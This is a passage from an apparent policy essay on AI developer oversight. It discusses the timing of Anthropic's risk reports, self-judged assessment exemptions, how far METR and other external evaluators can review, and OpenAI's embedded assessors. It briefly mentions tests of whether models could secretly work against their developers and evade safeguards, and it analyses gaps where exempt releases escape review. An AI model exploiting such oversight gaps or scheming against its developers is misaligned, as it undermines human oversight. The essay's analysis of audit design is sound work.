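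The wait can also be longer than the six-month limit implies. Anthropic can set a report's cut-off date up to 30 days before publication, so a model released on 16 July would have missed the August report and might not appear in one until mid-February 2027, seven months later. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, thought even the one-month lag now seemed like "quite a while".

Anthropic's remedy is to publish a separate analysis if it releases a model that it judges "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has already analysed in public. Anthropic therefore still decides which updates are significant. An analysis in an ordinary system card counts as public analysis, so a short discussion of a small update could raise the baseline for the next one.

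Fixed deadlines can also hurt the quality of the tests. In 2024 Anthropic finished a round of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline and said the delay had allowed better testing. It then extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. The reason is sensible, but the change doubled the time a model could go without evaluation. Outsiders can at least see the change because the rule specified an interval.

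### Who may review a decision not to assess?

No outside evaluator working with Anthropic or OpenAI appears to have an express right to review a decision not to assess a release. The European Commission can overrule a developer in some cases, but the newer arrangements mostly concern models the companies have already chosen to assess.

Anthropic's policy requires an outside review of a Risk Report only if the report covers a model that has crossed the company's threshold for automated AI research and the public version omits important information. Anthropic decides whether the model has crossed that threshold. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can also request a review and must approve the reviewers. Mowshowitz noted that the Trust had not requested one for the August report.

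The policy also provides for a third party to check, about once a year, whether Anthropic followed its own main procedures. This reviewer might notice if Anthropic failed to publish a required analysis. But the check covers procedure and not "substantive outcomes", so it would probably not assess whether Anthropic was right to call an update insignificant.

METR has nevertheless reviewed several parts of Anthropic's reports and has disagreed publicly. In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR found that the February report did not adequately support the conclusion that this risk was very low. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of mid-July was low, but thought the models might plausibly have crossed the company's early warning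 threshold by then. A reviewer that can question a threshold decision could question an exemption just as well, if it could examine the exempt model.

The restrictions on METR's work have varied between projects. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, though it removed nothing. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave much more access but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Any of the several companies assessed in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* could have withdrawn partway through for any reason.

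In September, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to give evaluators access like an employee's. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), a team from METR began receiving this access in October, and METR will publish its results. With this access, METR could presumably learn of an exemption and ask to see the reasons for it, but Anthropic's announcement doesn't include this in METR's job.

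OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, names four assessors. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks:

- Apollo Research will examine whether selected models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice.
- Goodfire will analyse models during training.
- METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.
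- Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests.

None of the four tasks is a review of exemptions, though all are valuable. METR's is close to the opposite, since it concerns the largest training run, which OpenAI is least likely to exempt. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers thought the programme fell far short of what the company had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that they had less access than employees.

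The White House accord of September 2026 could lead to broader audits. Anthropic says the signatories pledged to work with "independent external auditors or evaluators", and OpenAI describes its own commitment as "independent assessments of our safety controls". The procedure for deciding which models to test is arguably one of those controls, so an auditor might examine it. But neither description mentions exemptions, and the accord is voluntary. California's SB 53 doesn't require developers to use outside evaluators.

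An auditor who receives only finished safety reports will never see the exempt releases. To check exemptions, an auditor would need a complete list of the company's releases and updates, and the right to choose which to examine.

### Objections

In the screening example, 3.6 of the 20 releases each year wait two weeks for a full assessment they didn't need, for a total delay of about seven weeks. The developer can reduce this by screening a near-final version while other work continues, and by investigating only the area that the screening flagged. Some delay would remain, and Anthropic's experience in 2024 suggests that a strict deadline for the full assessment could make the testing worse. It is safer to require the screening by launch day and hold back only the releases that fail it.

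A company with ten employees can't maintain a virology team. Anthropic recommends sparing smaller developers unnecessary work and notes that one analysis could cover a whole category of models, which reduces the cost. But a small company can still release a dangerous model, so an exemption based on company size alone would be a mistake. Shared automated tests would help more. Government bodies could also run them, as CAISI did for GLM-5.2, preferably before people download the model.

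Staff who write fifteen notices a year will be tempted to copy the last one. Scores and dates are harder to copy than reasons, but notices will still become a formality if nobody reads them. The best way to prevent this is random checks. If an outside body reviewed three of the fifteen at random, each would have a 20% chance of review. Even if the reviewers recognised only half of the bad exemptions, a developer claiming one would face a 10% chance of a successful challenge, the point at which the exemption stopped being worthwhile in the earlier example.

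A notice published on launch day reveals little about product plans, but its entry on training could help competitors. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish made a similar argument for the redactions in METR's assessment of how fast AI was accelerating the company's research. He said the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could be a "roadmap for others to go faster", but accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

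That concern is more serious for an account of research methods than for a notice, which needs test scores and only a rough description of the training. A developer could publish ranges and give the exact figures to a reviewer. It could also let the reviewer disclose that the developer had redacted something and whether the reviewer's findings depended on it, as Anthropic's agreement with METR did.
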